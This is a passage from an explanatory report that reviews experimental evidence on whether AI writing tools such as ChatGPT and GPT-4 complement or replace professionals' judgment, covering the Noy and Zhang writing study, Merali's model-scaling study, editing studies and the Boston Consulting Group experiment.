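# Do AI writing tools complement or replace professional judgment? The evidence from knowledge work

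## What it means for AI to complement or replace judgment

Generative AI is software that produces text or other content on request. Most of the systems people use at work are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage or answer a question. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made them familiar to the public. These models are most relevant to knowledge work, which is non-routine mental work that produces text, analysis, advice or decisions, such as a consultant's slides or a support agent's reply to a customer. In experiments since 2023, professionals have on average done such work better with AI than without it.

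That finding doesn't show what happens to the professional's contribution, because output can rise whether AI complements a person's judgment or replaces it. AI complements judgment when it makes that judgment add more to the result, and replaces it when the result is as good without the person's judgment.

### Goal-setting and checking

"Judgment" covers at least two abilities, goal-setting and checking. For example, a manager at a dairy who has to announce a yoghurt recall first decides what the press release must do. It must get customers to stop eating the yoghurt and tell them how to get a refund, in words that the company's lawyers can accept. Once someone has written a draft, she checks it against those goals, including whether the batch number is right and whether a hurried reader would know which pots to throw away. She then approves the draft or sends it back. Writing the draft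 is execution, which takes up most of the hours and is the part that a language model most visibly takes over.

Judging an AI's output depends on first deciding what the output should achieve. In *Framing, Judging, Steering*, a proposal for teaching students to work with AI, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) describe "framing" as turning a vague problem into a specified task, including what an adequate answer must satisfy, and "judging" as evaluating the output. If the dairy manager never settled whether she was writing for customers or for shareholders, she could still spot a wrong date, but she could not tell whether the draft suited its readers. A third skill, "steering", means giving the AI corrective instructions. It draws on both of the others, since the manager has to know what is wrong and what she wanted instead. Apartsin and Aperstein also expect judging to transfer less well than framing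 from one field to another, because it rests on knowledge of the subject, though they have not yet tested this on people.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) separates "preference-setting" from "verification competence" and argues that verification is the kind of skill that fades without practice, while preference-setting is less obviously at risk. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) divides judgment differently. In its mathematical model, a tool always complements the ability to see where work could be improved, but not always the ability to pick the right action in a given situation. The same economists had earlier argued that a lower price for prediction can raise the value of judgment. So AI can complement one part of a person's judgment and replace another part in the same job.

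### The value of the work that remains

The value of a person's judgment to a piece of work is how much better the result is with it than without it. AI complements judgment when it increases that difference and replaces judgment when it reduces the difference to zero. Many cases can fall in between, where judgment still helps, but less than it did without AI.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, compare two imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance. One guides an untrained person through each inspection and repair, leaving the worker to do little more than look and follow instructions. The other recommends tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who needs experience to use the advice. Either tool could get more aircraft back into service per hour of work, but the first makes the mechanic's training unnecessary, while the second lets trained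 mechanics do harder repairs. The paper also compares five kinds of technology and concludes that all five raise productivity, but that only technologies that create new tasks unambiguously raise the value of human expertise, while automation lowers it.

Whether AI complements or replaces judgment depends largely on which tasks it takes over. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, considers a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents. If the quality of legal strategy depends on how much attention she can give it, the time saved makes her strategic judgment more valuable. But there could also be less legal work to do, and fewer lawyers doing it. When AI removes the routine part of a job, fewer people can do the harder work that remains, so wages may rise while employment falls. Removing the expert part can instead lower wages and raise employment.

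Wages are a poor measure of what judgment contributes, though, because expertise earns a high wage only when it is scarce. If an AI tool taught thousands of newcomers to check press releases well, checking would pay less, even though it would matter as much to each release as before.

### The person alone, the AI alone, and the two together

An experiment can measure how well people do a task alone, how well AI does it alone, and how well the two do it together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses these measurements to define two outcomes. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone, and synergy means that the two together do better than either does alone.

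Augmentation is the easier standard to meet, and it is the natural one where law, ethics or safety requires a person to do the work. But Vaccaro and colleagues point out that most people who speak of the potential of human–AI teams mean synergy, since without it one would use whichever partner was better.

This example uses invented numbers to show why it matters to measure how AI performs alone. Three offices each produce 100 press releases under each arrangement, and a panel counts how many are fit to publish.

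| Office | Manager alone | AI alone | Manager with AI | Gain over manager alone | Gain over AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 70 | 60 | 84 | +14 | +24 |
| Centre | 70 | 84 | 84 | +14 | 0 |
| South | 70 | 90 | 84 | +14 | −6 |

A researcher who compared managers with and without AI would find the same gain in all three offices, 14 more good releases per hundred. But if the offices published the AI's drafts without a manager's review, North would produce 24 fewer good releases per hundred. Centre would produce just as many, because the AI's drafts are as good before its manager reads them as after, and South would produce more.

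The difference comes from the manager's edits to the AI's drafts. Her contribution equals the number of bad drafts she repairs minus the number of good drafts she spoils. In North, the AI produces 40 bad drafts. She might repair 27 of them and spoil 3 good ones, a net gain of 24 good drafts. In South, only 10 drafts are bad. If she repairs 2 and spoils 8 good ones, the office ends up with 6 fewer good drafts.

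*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives a mathematical account of synergy for decisions that are either right or wrong. Synergy requires the final decision, which combines the person's and the AI's judgments, to be more likely to be right than either judgment alone. Whether a pair achieves this depends on how well either partner can recognise and correct the other's errors. If the pair keeps every answer they agree on, they can gain only from cases where they disagree, so a person and an AI that make the same mistakes cannot achieve synergy, however accurate they are.

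Both patterns occur in practice. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people alone were 55% accurate at judging whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI alone was 73% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate. At identifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

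Few experiments allow this check. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later survey of experiments with generative AI, collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers, and only 171 of them came with a measurement of the AI alone.

AI can produce synergy without complementing judgment. (Some researchers, including Campagner and colleagues, use "complementarity" to mean synergy, which makes the two easy to confuse.) Synergy shows that the person adds something, but AI complements her judgment only if it makes that judgment add more than it did before. In the North example, if the managers with the best judgment get 76 releases right without AI and those with the worst get 64, the gap is 12. If AI takes them to 93 and 75, the gap grows to 18, and good judgment makes more difference than before. If AI takes them to 86 and 82 instead, the average is still 84 and the office still has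 synergy, but the gap shrinks to 4.

Comparing AI's effects on stronger and weaker workers helps show whether it complements or replaces judgment, but stronger workers usually write faster and more fluently as well as judging better. When AI narrows the gap between them and their colleagues, it may have replaced their fluency without making their judgment less valuable.

In the table, "AI alone" seldom means that no human judgment went in, because a researcher chose the task, wrote the instructions and decided what would count as a good answer. An AI-alone result is therefore better evidence of whether the work needs a person to check it than of whether it needs a person to set its goals. The "manager alone" result can change over time. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, argue for assessing people's unassisted ability separately from what they achieve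 with the system, because one can fall while the other rises. If a year of relying on AI left North's managers able to produce only 60 good releases unaided, the measured gain from AI would grow from 14 to 24 with no improvement in the releases they produce with AI.

### How researchers measure the effect

If a company lets its staff choose whether to use an AI tool, the most eager or skilled people may choose it first, and their results will make the tool look more effective than it is. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who gets the tool. The two groups then differ only by chance in everything else, and those differences tend to shrink as the groups get larger. Researchers used this method with 52 software developers learning a new programming library, some with AI and some without.

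Companies often refuse to assign a tool to employees at random, but they may introduce it to some teams earlier than others, which is called a staggered rollout. Researchers then compare the change in teams that have the tool with the change over the same months in teams that are still waiting. A software assistant reached 5,172 customer-support agents this way. The method works as long as both sets of teams would have changed by the same amount without the tool. If managers gave the tool first to teams that were already improving, researchers would wrongly attribute that improvement to the AI.

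Someone also has to decide how good the work is. Blind graders do not know who or what produced each piece, so their opinion of AI cannot directly sway their marks, but they can still disagree about quality. Experienced professionals graded blind for GDPval, an OpenAI test of tasks from 44 occupations, and Margondai and colleagues note that agreement between the graders was limited.

Because one experiment marks essays out of seven and another counts solved problems, researchers often express effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely results spread around their average. If press releases score 60 out of 100 on average with a standard deviation of 10, roughly two-thirds of them will usually fall between 50 and 70. A gain of 5 points is then half a standard deviation, enough to lift an average writer above about 69% of the unaided group. If the standard deviation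 were 20, the same gain would be only a quarter of a standard deviation. Hedges' *g*, which appears in surveys of many experiments, is a similar measure that corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate effects. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Effects of the same size may still matter very differently to an employer if one is on speed and the other on accuracy.

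A simpler confusion is between percentage points and percent. When the share of good press releases goes from 70% to 84%, it rises by 14 percentage points (84 − 70), but by 20 percent, because 14 is a fifth of 70.

### Why the model and the date matter

Research on AI ages quickly. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 tests of generative AI published between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each test was a median of 281 days old at publication, and in 35 of the 40, the developer of at least one model had already released a successor. Iacono chose the tests for variety, so the figures give an idea of the delay but do not describe the whole field. A successor can perform much better than the model it replaces. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% and its later GPT-5 scored 74.9%, though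 the test conditions also changed.

A new model immediately raises the AI-alone figure in the table of three offices, but not the manager-alone figure. North's results could come to resemble Centre's within a year, even if its staff don't change. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) puts this in mathematical form. In its model, synergy is possible only if improving AI becomes strong enough to help a person before it is strong enough to replace them. The more the person's knowledge overlaps with the AI's, the narrower the range of AI ability in which the pair outperforms either one alone.

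Changes in the manager-with-AI figure depend on what people do with the drafts, and people's habits change more slowly than software. Suppose an experiment in 2023 found that managers overlooked half of the mistakes in fluent AI drafts. A newer model might make far fewer mistakes, which would put the experiment's count of bad press releases out of date. But managers might still skim the drafts, or read them with even less care because mistakes had become rare. A finding about human behaviour can therefore remain true after its numbers are out of date. The pattern of augmentation without synergy has held up in this way. Vaccaro and colleagues found it in 2024 among experiments with mostly older kinds of AI, and again in 2026 among almost entirely different experiments with generative AI. Iacono also expects findings about trust, learning and workflow to age more slowly than test scores, but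 warns that they still depend on the model. People who learned to distrust a system that often invented facts, for example, may treat a more reliable one differently.

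## Professional writing with ChatGPT: the Noy and Zhang experiment

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports one of the earliest randomised experiments on ChatGPT at work. In January and February 2023, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two ordinary professional writing tasks each and let half of them use ChatGPT for the second. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

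The participants were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resource professionals and managers. They had worked in their occupations for about ten years on average, and signed up through Prolific, a website where people do research tasks for pay. Each assignment took 20 to 30 minutes and resembled something from the participant's own job: a press release, a short report, a plan for analysing data, or a delicate email, for example about a company's restructuring. Participants earned $10, plus up to $14 for good grades. Three experienced professionals from the same occupations graded each piece from 1 to 7, without knowing who had used ChatGPT. Graders could earn a bonus for agreeing with one another.

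Between the two tasks, the treatment group signed up for ChatGPT and received some guidance on using it. The control group signed up for Overleaf, a technical document editor of little use for the task, so that both groups had to register for a tool. In the treatment group, 80% chose to use ChatGPT. About 10 to 20% of the control group also used it, so the difference between the groups probably understates ChatGPT's effect.

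The control group spent an average of 27 minutes on the second task. Access to ChatGPT cut the time by 11 minutes, or 40%, and raised grades by 18%, from about 3.8 to 4.5 on the seven-point scale. *Science* published these results in July 2023. Many accounts of the experiment instead draw on Noy and Zhang's working paper from March of that year, which has slightly fewer participants and a very different number for one important result.

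| | Working paper, March 2023 | Published article, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 444 | 453 |
| Reduction in time | 37% | 40% |
| Correlation between first and second grades, control group | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| The same correlation, ChatGPT group | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Reported submitting ChatGPT's first output unedited | 68% | 33% |
| Conclusion about workers | ChatGPT mostly substitutes for their effort | Could point to displacement or augmentation |

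### Who gained most

The correlations in the table measure how well a person's first grade predicted their second, where 1 means perfectly and 0 means not at all. In the working paper, the correlation was 0.49 in the control group, where people who did well on the first task mostly did well on the second. ChatGPT roughly halved it, to 0.25. (The published correlations are lower in both groups, probably because they compare single grades from the same grader, which are noisier than averages.) With ChatGPT, people who had done badly on the first task gained one or two points and saved about ten minutes. Those who had done well saved about as much time but kept the same grade.

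ChatGPT narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker writers, much as AI suggestions did between customer-support agents. If it had done so only by supplying fluent prose, people with good ideas and poor prose should have gained the most. Noy and Zhang asked participants to rank their own communication skills against their problem solving and creativity, and also identified those whose first piece scored lower for writing than overall. People with comparatively poor writing skills did not gain more by either measure. Both measures are crude, but ChatGPT also raised grades for content and originality about as much as grades for writing, which suggests that it supplied ideas as well as sentences.

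### Whether editing improved the drafts

Participants reported that without ChatGPT they spent about a quarter of their time brainstorming, half writing a rough draft and a quarter editing. With ChatGPT, they reported that the share spent drafting fell by more than half and the share spent editing more than doubled. This looks like a shift from producing text to checking it, as one would expect if the person's judgment still mattered.

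In the working paper, Noy and Zhang tested whether ChatGPT complemented people's skills. They reasoned that if it did, participants should spend a good deal of time editing the output or prompting ChatGPT again in the hope of a better grade, or their finished essays should score higher than ChatGPT's raw output, which Noy and Zhang also gave to the graders, or both.

In Noy and Zhang's working paper, 68% of the treatment group reported submitting ChatGPT's first output without editing it. Noy and Zhang also saved a copy of each participant's text every minute. In these copies, people were active for only about three minutes after a large block of text appeared. Those who stayed active longer did not get better grades. On average, the assisted essays scored no higher than ChatGPT's raw output.

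Three minutes of editing is hard to reconcile with the participants' own account, since more than half of a 17-minute task would be over eight minutes. The saved copies may have missed time that people spent reading the draft or talking to ChatGPT, and people are not very accurate about how they divided up a quarter of an hour. What they did in that time did not raise their grades above those of the raw output.

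In the published article, only 33% reported submitting ChatGPT's first output unedited, while 53% said they had edited it. But the editing was slight. Those who reported editing were active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting, most of them for no more than two, and they typically changed a placeholder or rearranged a sentence. Noy and Zhang still found no link between editing time and grades, and no advantage for participants' texts over ChatGPT's raw output.

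In their working paper, Noy and Zhang concluded that ChatGPT largely substitutes for workers' effort and warned that demand for workers may fall. They dropped that conclusion in *Science*, where they write that the evidence could point either way, since ChatGPT did the work with little human input but also let people finish much faster. That is a reasonable position on jobs, because cheaper writing could lead companies to order more of it, but it has less bearing on judgment. Someone who pastes in ChatGPT's answer and finishes ten minutes early is more productive, but if the raw answer would have earned the same grade, their editing added nothing the graders could detect. The experiment is a real example of what happens in the invented office called Centre, where managers with AI do better than managers alone but no better than the AI.

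### How far this amounts to replacement

The result depends on the graders, who agreed only moderately. The correlation between two graders of the same essay averaged 0.44. Averaging three grades reduces the noise and, by a standard formula, raises the reliability to (3 × 0.44) / (1 + 2 × 0.44), or about 0.70, where 1 would be perfect. That was enough to detect the gain from ChatGPT, which was about 0.45 standard deviations. The grades would probably have revealed a similar gain from editing, but could easily have missed a small one.

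The lack of correlation between editing time and grades is weaker evidence than it first appears. People might have edited for longer when ChatGPT gave them a poor draft and brought it up to the usual standard, so editing could have helped even though the correlation was zero. The comparison with raw output avoids this problem, provided that the participants' drafts were about as good as the ones the researchers generated.

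A more serious limitation is that the tasks gave participants very little to check, and nobody verified facts. Participants had no client whose preferences they knew and no past dealings to draw on. The instructions contained everything they needed, so they could paste them straight into ChatGPT. Winn (2023), in *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, a report from MIT's news office, explains that the researchers could not expect anonymous participants to know a particular company, and did not think it feasible to hire fact-checkers. In the yoghurt recall, the dairy manager's most valuable correction might be to the batch number, but a grader in this experiment could not have known that the number was wrong.

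The researchers had also set most of the goals by deciding what each document was for and writing that down. The experiment is therefore evidence about a fairly narrow kind of judgment, the kind needed to improve a generic text whose purpose someone else has decided. For that kind of judgment, with these participants and GPT-3.5, "replace" is a better description than "complement". The experiment can't show whether ChatGPT replaces the judgment of a grant writer who knows what a particular foundation turned down last year.

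Participants' later experience supports this. Two weeks after the experiment, 34% of the treatment group and 18% of the control group had used ChatGPT in their jobs in the previous week. Users rated its usefulness at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.4 during the experiment. About a third of the non-users said it was no use in their work, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products. Noy and Zhang expect ChatGPT to save less time in the real economy than in their experiment, and to complement workers more.

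Pay could also explain why people edited so little. Under one of the two main pay schemes, each extra point on a task was worth $1. Prolific's usual rate was $12 an hour, so ten more minutes of editing cost a participant about $2 in lost time and was worth it only if it raised the grade by two points, which few edits do. But the other scheme added $3 for a grade of 6 or 7, and Noy and Zhang found no sign that editing helped there either. They also required a fifth of the participants to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task, which removed any reason to hurry. ChatGPT raised grades in that group by 0.33 standard deviations, no more than it did among other participants, although the group was too small for a precise estimate.

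Rewards change how people use AI text. In *Incentives shape how humans co-create with generative AI* (2026), a randomised trial in creative writing, participants paid for originality copied fewer of the AI's suggestions word for word than those paid for quality alone. They used the AI more for brainstorming, proofreading and particular edits, and their writing was more varied as a group. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) found a related problem among professional illustrators. AI helped them produce a decent picture quickly but greatly reduced the benefit of further effort, and many of them settled for lower final quality to save time. The amount of editing in any experiment therefore reflects the rewards as well as what the person could have added.

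### Editing with newer models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) suggests that editing can now make good drafts worse. In this experiment, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers worked with either no AI or one of 13 language models of different sizes and ages. The set-up was close to Noy and Zhang's. Most participants came from Prolific, the tasks took about 26 minutes, and experienced peers graded the work out of seven. A grade of 5 or more doubled the $15 fee.

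Merali compared the models' own answers with people's work on the tasks that needed no outside software, such as writing an analytical report or interpreting a statistical test. People without AI averaged a grade of 3.52 on these tasks, and people with AI averaged 4.34. The models' own answers improved steadily with the computing power used to train them, by about half a point for each tenfold increase, and the best models averaged more than 6. But the grades of people using the models stayed near 4.35 whether they had a small early model or one of the largest.

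The same average grade was therefore an improvement on what the weakest models scored alone, but a decline from what the strongest did. The weakest models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 alone, and people using them scored more than half a point higher. The strongest scored between 5 and 6 alone, and people using them scored roughly 0.7 to 1.7 points lower. In the table of three offices, Merali's participants correspond to North when they used the weak models and to South when they used the strong ones.

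Averages alone can't prove Merali's conclusion that people actively degraded the best drafts, though it may be right. Participants worked through a chat window, and some may never have asked the model to do the whole task, in which case they had no excellent draft to degrade. The AI-alone grades also come from only 109 responses, and they varied widely for reasons other than the model's size. Even so, a participant who handed in a strong model's complete answer would probably have earned the bonus, and many didn't. Either they couldn't tell how good the answer was or they never obtained it, and in both cases their involvement lowered the quality of the result.

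Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied editing more closely in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*. They asked 297 people with a background in computer science, most of them students, to revise abstracts of scientific papers for an imaginary conference. Some received the published abstract of a real paper and others a version written by GPT-4o. Half of each group knew which kind they had. Participants could earn a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers, who did not know the text's origin, accepted their revision.

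Reviewers accepted 71% of the revised AI abstracts when the author did not know the source and 77% when the author did, compared with 73% and 74% for the human ones. None of these differences is statistically clear. Reviewers were more likely to accept abstracts with more edits, perhaps because editing helped, or only because careful people both edit more and edit better. Reviewers never saw the unedited AI abstracts, so the acceptance rates can't show whether the authors improved them.

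Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, analysed 869 keystroke records from that experiment and scored the texts before and after editing with 25 automatic measures of style. Before editing, the AI abstracts had clearer sentences than the human ones but connected ideas less well between sentences. This weakness remained after about 300 keystroke-level edits per abstract. The AI abstracts became more economical, but less clear about who was doing what. People with at least a master's degree were also less willing to restructure a text when they knew that an AI had written it, and replaced words and phrases instead. That seems the wrong choice, because replacing words does little to connect ideas.

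Editors improved the weakest passages and tended to harm the strongest, much as Merali's participants did with weak and strong models. Almost any change would produce part of this pattern, because a passage that already scores near the top has more room to fall than to rise. Language models showed the same pattern when Da Silva and colleagues used them as editors. The automatic scores also don't measure accuracy, so an author would get no credit for correcting a false claim in a well-written sentence.

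Real job applications involve an actual client and a worker who knows their own history, conditions that Noy and Zhang had to leave out. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. In April 2023 the site gave some of its members a tool that wrote a cover letter for a job with one click. Workers submitted more than 75% of these letters within a minute, and about 5% after five minutes or more. People who had written more closely tailored letters before the tool arrived spent longer on the AI's drafts, but the tool improved their letters less. Once tailored letters had become easy to produce, the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by about half, and employers relied more on workers' past reviews.

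In this market, unlike in Noy and Zhang's experiment, longer editing was associated with better results. Cui and colleagues compared each worker's own applications and found that about three more minutes between generating a letter and sending it went with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of a job offer, a large difference when the average chance is 0.44%. The extra minutes may have let workers add details about themselves that the tool lacked. But people probably also take more care over the jobs that suit them best, and employers may have hired them for the fit rather than the letter. Neither study randomly assigned which drafts got extra editing, which would be needed to separate the two explanations.

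## Management consultants with GPT-4: the Boston Consulting Group experiment

Noy and Zhang's tasks gave participants little to check. A few months later, an experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) included a task with a single right answer, and the researchers designed it so that AI would get it wrong. The consultants used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model and the successor to GPT-3.5, which Noy and Zhang had tested. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4 greatly improved the consultants' work on one set of tasks but led many of them to the wrong conclusion on another.

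The researchers describe the limit of what AI does well as a "jagged frontier" because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on different sides of it. For example, some language models of the time were good at generating product ideas but made mistakes in basic arithmetic, which most people would expect to be easier for a computer. A worker therefore can't tell from a task's apparent difficulty whether AI will help with it.

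The experiment became famous through a working paper in September 2023. The journal *Organization Science* published a revised version in March 2026, with a lower estimate of the quality gain. The results below come from the revised version.

### How the experiment worked

The 758 participants were about 7% of BCG's consultants below management level, most of them early in their careers. They volunteered, and each set aside five hours in May or June 2023. Participants who made an honest effort earned a credit towards their annual bonus, unless they finished in the bottom 5%. BCG also told supervisors which participants had finished in the top 20%.

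The experiment had two arms with different participants. In one, 385 consultants developed a new shoe. In the other, 373 consultants advised a fictitious clothing company on which of its brands to invest in. Participants in each arm first did a similar task without AI to provide an individual baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a 30-minute overview of how to write good instructions for it.

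| | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe tasks** | | | |
| Average quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Brand case** | | | |
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the advice, from 1 to 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

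### Eighteen tasks that suited GPT-4

The shoe arm had 18 short tasks that followed a product from first idea to launch. Consultants proposed at least ten shoes for a neglected market or sport, chose the best, described a prototype, divided the market into customer groups, wrote slogans and a press release, and composed a memo to inspire employees. An executive at a large footwear company confirmed that the steps closely matched the firm's own process. The researchers had chosen these tasks after tests showed that GPT-4 could do them well from simple instructions.

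Three business students graded each answer blind. Access to GPT-4 raised average quality by 30%, or by 34% for those who also received the overview. A randomly chosen consultant with GPT-4 would outscore a randomly chosen consultant without it about 93% of the time, or about 98% of the time if the one with GPT-4 had also received the overview.

The percentages depend on how harshly the graders mark unaided work. Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2023), BCG's members of the research team, reported a 40% gain in an early account, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*. At that time, two people graded each answer rather than three, and the unaided consultants averaged 4.10 rather than 4.38. When the researchers had GPT-4 grade the answers instead, the unaided group scored 7.10. The AI-assisted work still scored more than a point higher, but on that baseline the gain was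 only 17 to 19%.

GPT-4 also increased the share of tasks completed by about 10 percentage points, or 12%. Everyone had to stay for the full 90 minutes, so the researchers measured speed by when people reached the final task, a long outline for a magazine article. Consultants with GPT-4 reached it about 25% sooner. Those without GPT-4 took 84 minutes on average, which left almost no time for the outline, so they might have closed some of the gap in quality if they had had more time.

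Because business students may not be the best judges of shoes, the researchers recruited graders who were studying product or industrial design and had experience with footwear. Three of these graders regraded all 18 tasks, with two of them marking nearly every answer. They found larger gains than the business students had, 36% with GPT-4 and 39% when consultants also had the overview. When design graders scored each shoe idea separately and only for creativity, the gains were much smaller, at 12% and 14%. So GPT-4 made the ideas modestly more creative, and more of its benefit came from what the consultants then did with an idea, or from qualities other than creativity.

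Weaker consultants gained more than stronger ones. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that, compared with their own baseline scores, consultants in the bottom half on the baseline task scored 31% higher on the shoe tasks with AI, and those in the top half scored 11% higher. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the halves. Some people were in the bottom half because they had a bad half-hour, and they would tend to improve on the next task even without AI, while some in the top half were lucky and would tend to score lower. Noy and Zhang avoid this problem by comparing with a control group.

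The consultants' scores on the shoe tasks varied more with AI than without it. The standard deviation was 0.45 without AI, 0.61 with GPT-4, and 0.52 with GPT-4 and the overview. AI reduced the advantage of people who had done well on the baseline task, but other differences, perhaps in how people used GPT-4, widened the spread.

The shoe arm is strong evidence of augmentation, but it can't show synergy because none of the three groups tested GPT-4 without a consultant. Candelon and colleagues found that answers tended to be worse the further they departed from GPT-4's draft. A 10% greater departure was associated with a drop of about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking. They conclude that people's attempts to improve the drafts made them worse. That may be right, and it agrees with what Merali later found with stronger models. But consultants had probably written some of the most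 different answers largely by themselves, and unaided answers scored lower anyway. In that case, the correlation would be weak evidence about the effect of editing. Candelon and colleagues also report that ideas from the GPT-4 groups were 41% less varied than those from the unaided group, and that editing did little to restore the variety.

### A case that GPT-4 got wrong

The other arm used a business case of the kind BCG gives in job interviews. The chief executive of Kleding, a fictitious clothing company, wants to know which of its three brands (Kleding Man, Kleding Woman or Kleding Kids) to invest in to increase revenue. Consultants received a spreadsheet of each brand's financial results and notes from interviews with people at the company. They had up to an hour to write a note of 500 to 750 words that named a brand, justified the choice and suggested what the company should do with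 that brand.

A consultant had to read the interview notes closely and then go back to the spreadsheet, because the notes held details that changed what its numbers meant, even though the spreadsheet appeared to contain everything needed to answer the question. In an invented example, a dairy's spreadsheet shows that yoghurt sales grew by 12% last year and cheese sales by 4%, which makes yoghurt seem the obvious choice. But the sales manager mentions in an interview that most of the yoghurt growth came from one supermarket chain, which has since started making its own. A consultant who used only the spreadsheet would do the sums correctly but recommend the wrong product.

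According to Harvard Business School, GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews. The researchers designed the case so that people could solve it but GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply pasted in the instructions and documents. They tested and revised it several times before the experiment.

Without AI, 109 of 129 consultants (84.5%) chose the right brand. With GPT-4 alone, 84 of 119 (70.6%) did, and with GPT-4 and the overview, 75 of 125 (60.0%) did. Across the two AI groups, 159 of 244 (65.2%) were right, about 19 percentage points lower than without AI.

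The paper's abstract mistakenly states that consultants with AI were "19% less likely" to be correct. The share who were correct fell by 19.3 percentage points, from 84.5% to 65.2%. That is a relative fall of about 23%, which is why Candelon and colleagues describe the same result as 23% worse. The share of consultants who gave the client the wrong advice more than doubled, from 15.5% to 34.8%.

In this arm, consultants across all three groups who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand than longer-serving colleagues. On the shoe tasks, length of service had no detectable effect on quality. Consultants evidently learn something on the job that helped with the brand case but not with the shoe tasks, at least as the graders marked them.

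### Why the overview did not help

The overview improved the shoe work slightly, by 0.18 points, but participants who received it did worse on the brand case, even though it included a warning. Only 60% of them chose the right brand, compared with 71% of those who had GPT-4 and no warning. Candelon and colleagues say that this group heard about the pitfalls of using GPT-4 to solve business problems, saw an example of its reasoning going wrong, and received advice not to rely on it heavily. The participants then practised with GPT-4 on the baseline case they had just solved alone.

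The evidence that the overview did harm is fairly weak, because a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in twelve if the overview had no effect. The evidence that it failed to protect people is much stronger, since consultants who received it still did far worse than those without AI.

Candelon and colleagues suspect that the training made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. The time they spent fits that explanation. Trained consultants finished in 26 minutes on average, compared with 31 for those who had GPT-4 without training and 38 for those without AI. All of them had an hour, and BCG does not reward its consultants for finishing early, so they had time and reason to reread the interviews. But the trained consultants may instead have been faster because they had learned to use the tool efficiently, and the experiment didn't measure confidence directly.

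The content of the overview may matter as much. A general warning that GPT-4 can reason badly doesn't help a consultant find the wrong sentence in an answer. To find it, she would have to compare the answer with the interview notes, which is most of the work of solving the case herself. The lessons on writing instructions, though, would help her get a fuller and better-argued note from GPT-4, whether or not it recommended the right brand. In informal conversations afterwards, many participants told Candelon and colleagues that they had found GPT-4's reasons very convincing.

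### Wrong answers that read better than right ones

Each note to Kleding's chief executive received two grades. One recorded whether the consultant had chosen the right brand. The other, which the researchers call "subjective coherence quality", measured how clear, well supported and persuasive the note was, on a scale from 1 to 10. BCG consultants from outside the experiment and business students gave the coherence grades without being told which brand was right. Their marking guide gave credit for practical proposals that fitted the chosen strategy, came with a detailed plan and drew on what people at the company had said.

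Consultants with GPT-4 scored 18% higher for the coherence of their notes than those without it, and 25% higher if they had also received the overview. The overview group also recommended the wrong brand most often.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also estimated the gain separately for right and wrong answers. The scores below add those estimates to the averages for unaided work. They are approximate because the estimates adjust for differences between consultants, such as baseline scores.

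| Coherence score | Wrong brand | Right brand |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5.33 | 5.95 |
| With GPT-4 | 7.10 | 6.68 |
| With GPT-4 and overview | 6.77 | 7.45 |

Wrong answers written with GPT-4 scored about 7, higher than right answers written without it, which scored about 6. The paper's chart of average scores also shows AI users scoring higher among both the right and the wrong answers. If the scores follow a bell curve with the spread the researchers report, a wrong answer written with GPT-4 would outscore a right answer written without it a little over 60% of the time.

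Differences in ability between the groups could explain part of the gap between the wrong answers with AI and the wrong answers without it. The few consultants who failed without AI were probably weaker than average, whereas GPT-4 may have misled some very able ones, who write good notes anyway. Ability can't easily explain why the wrong answers with AI also scored higher than the right answers without it, because the consultants who solved the case alone were presumably able too, and they averaged only 5.95. This second comparison also involves more notes, 85 against 109, whereas only 20 consultants chose the wrong brand without AI.

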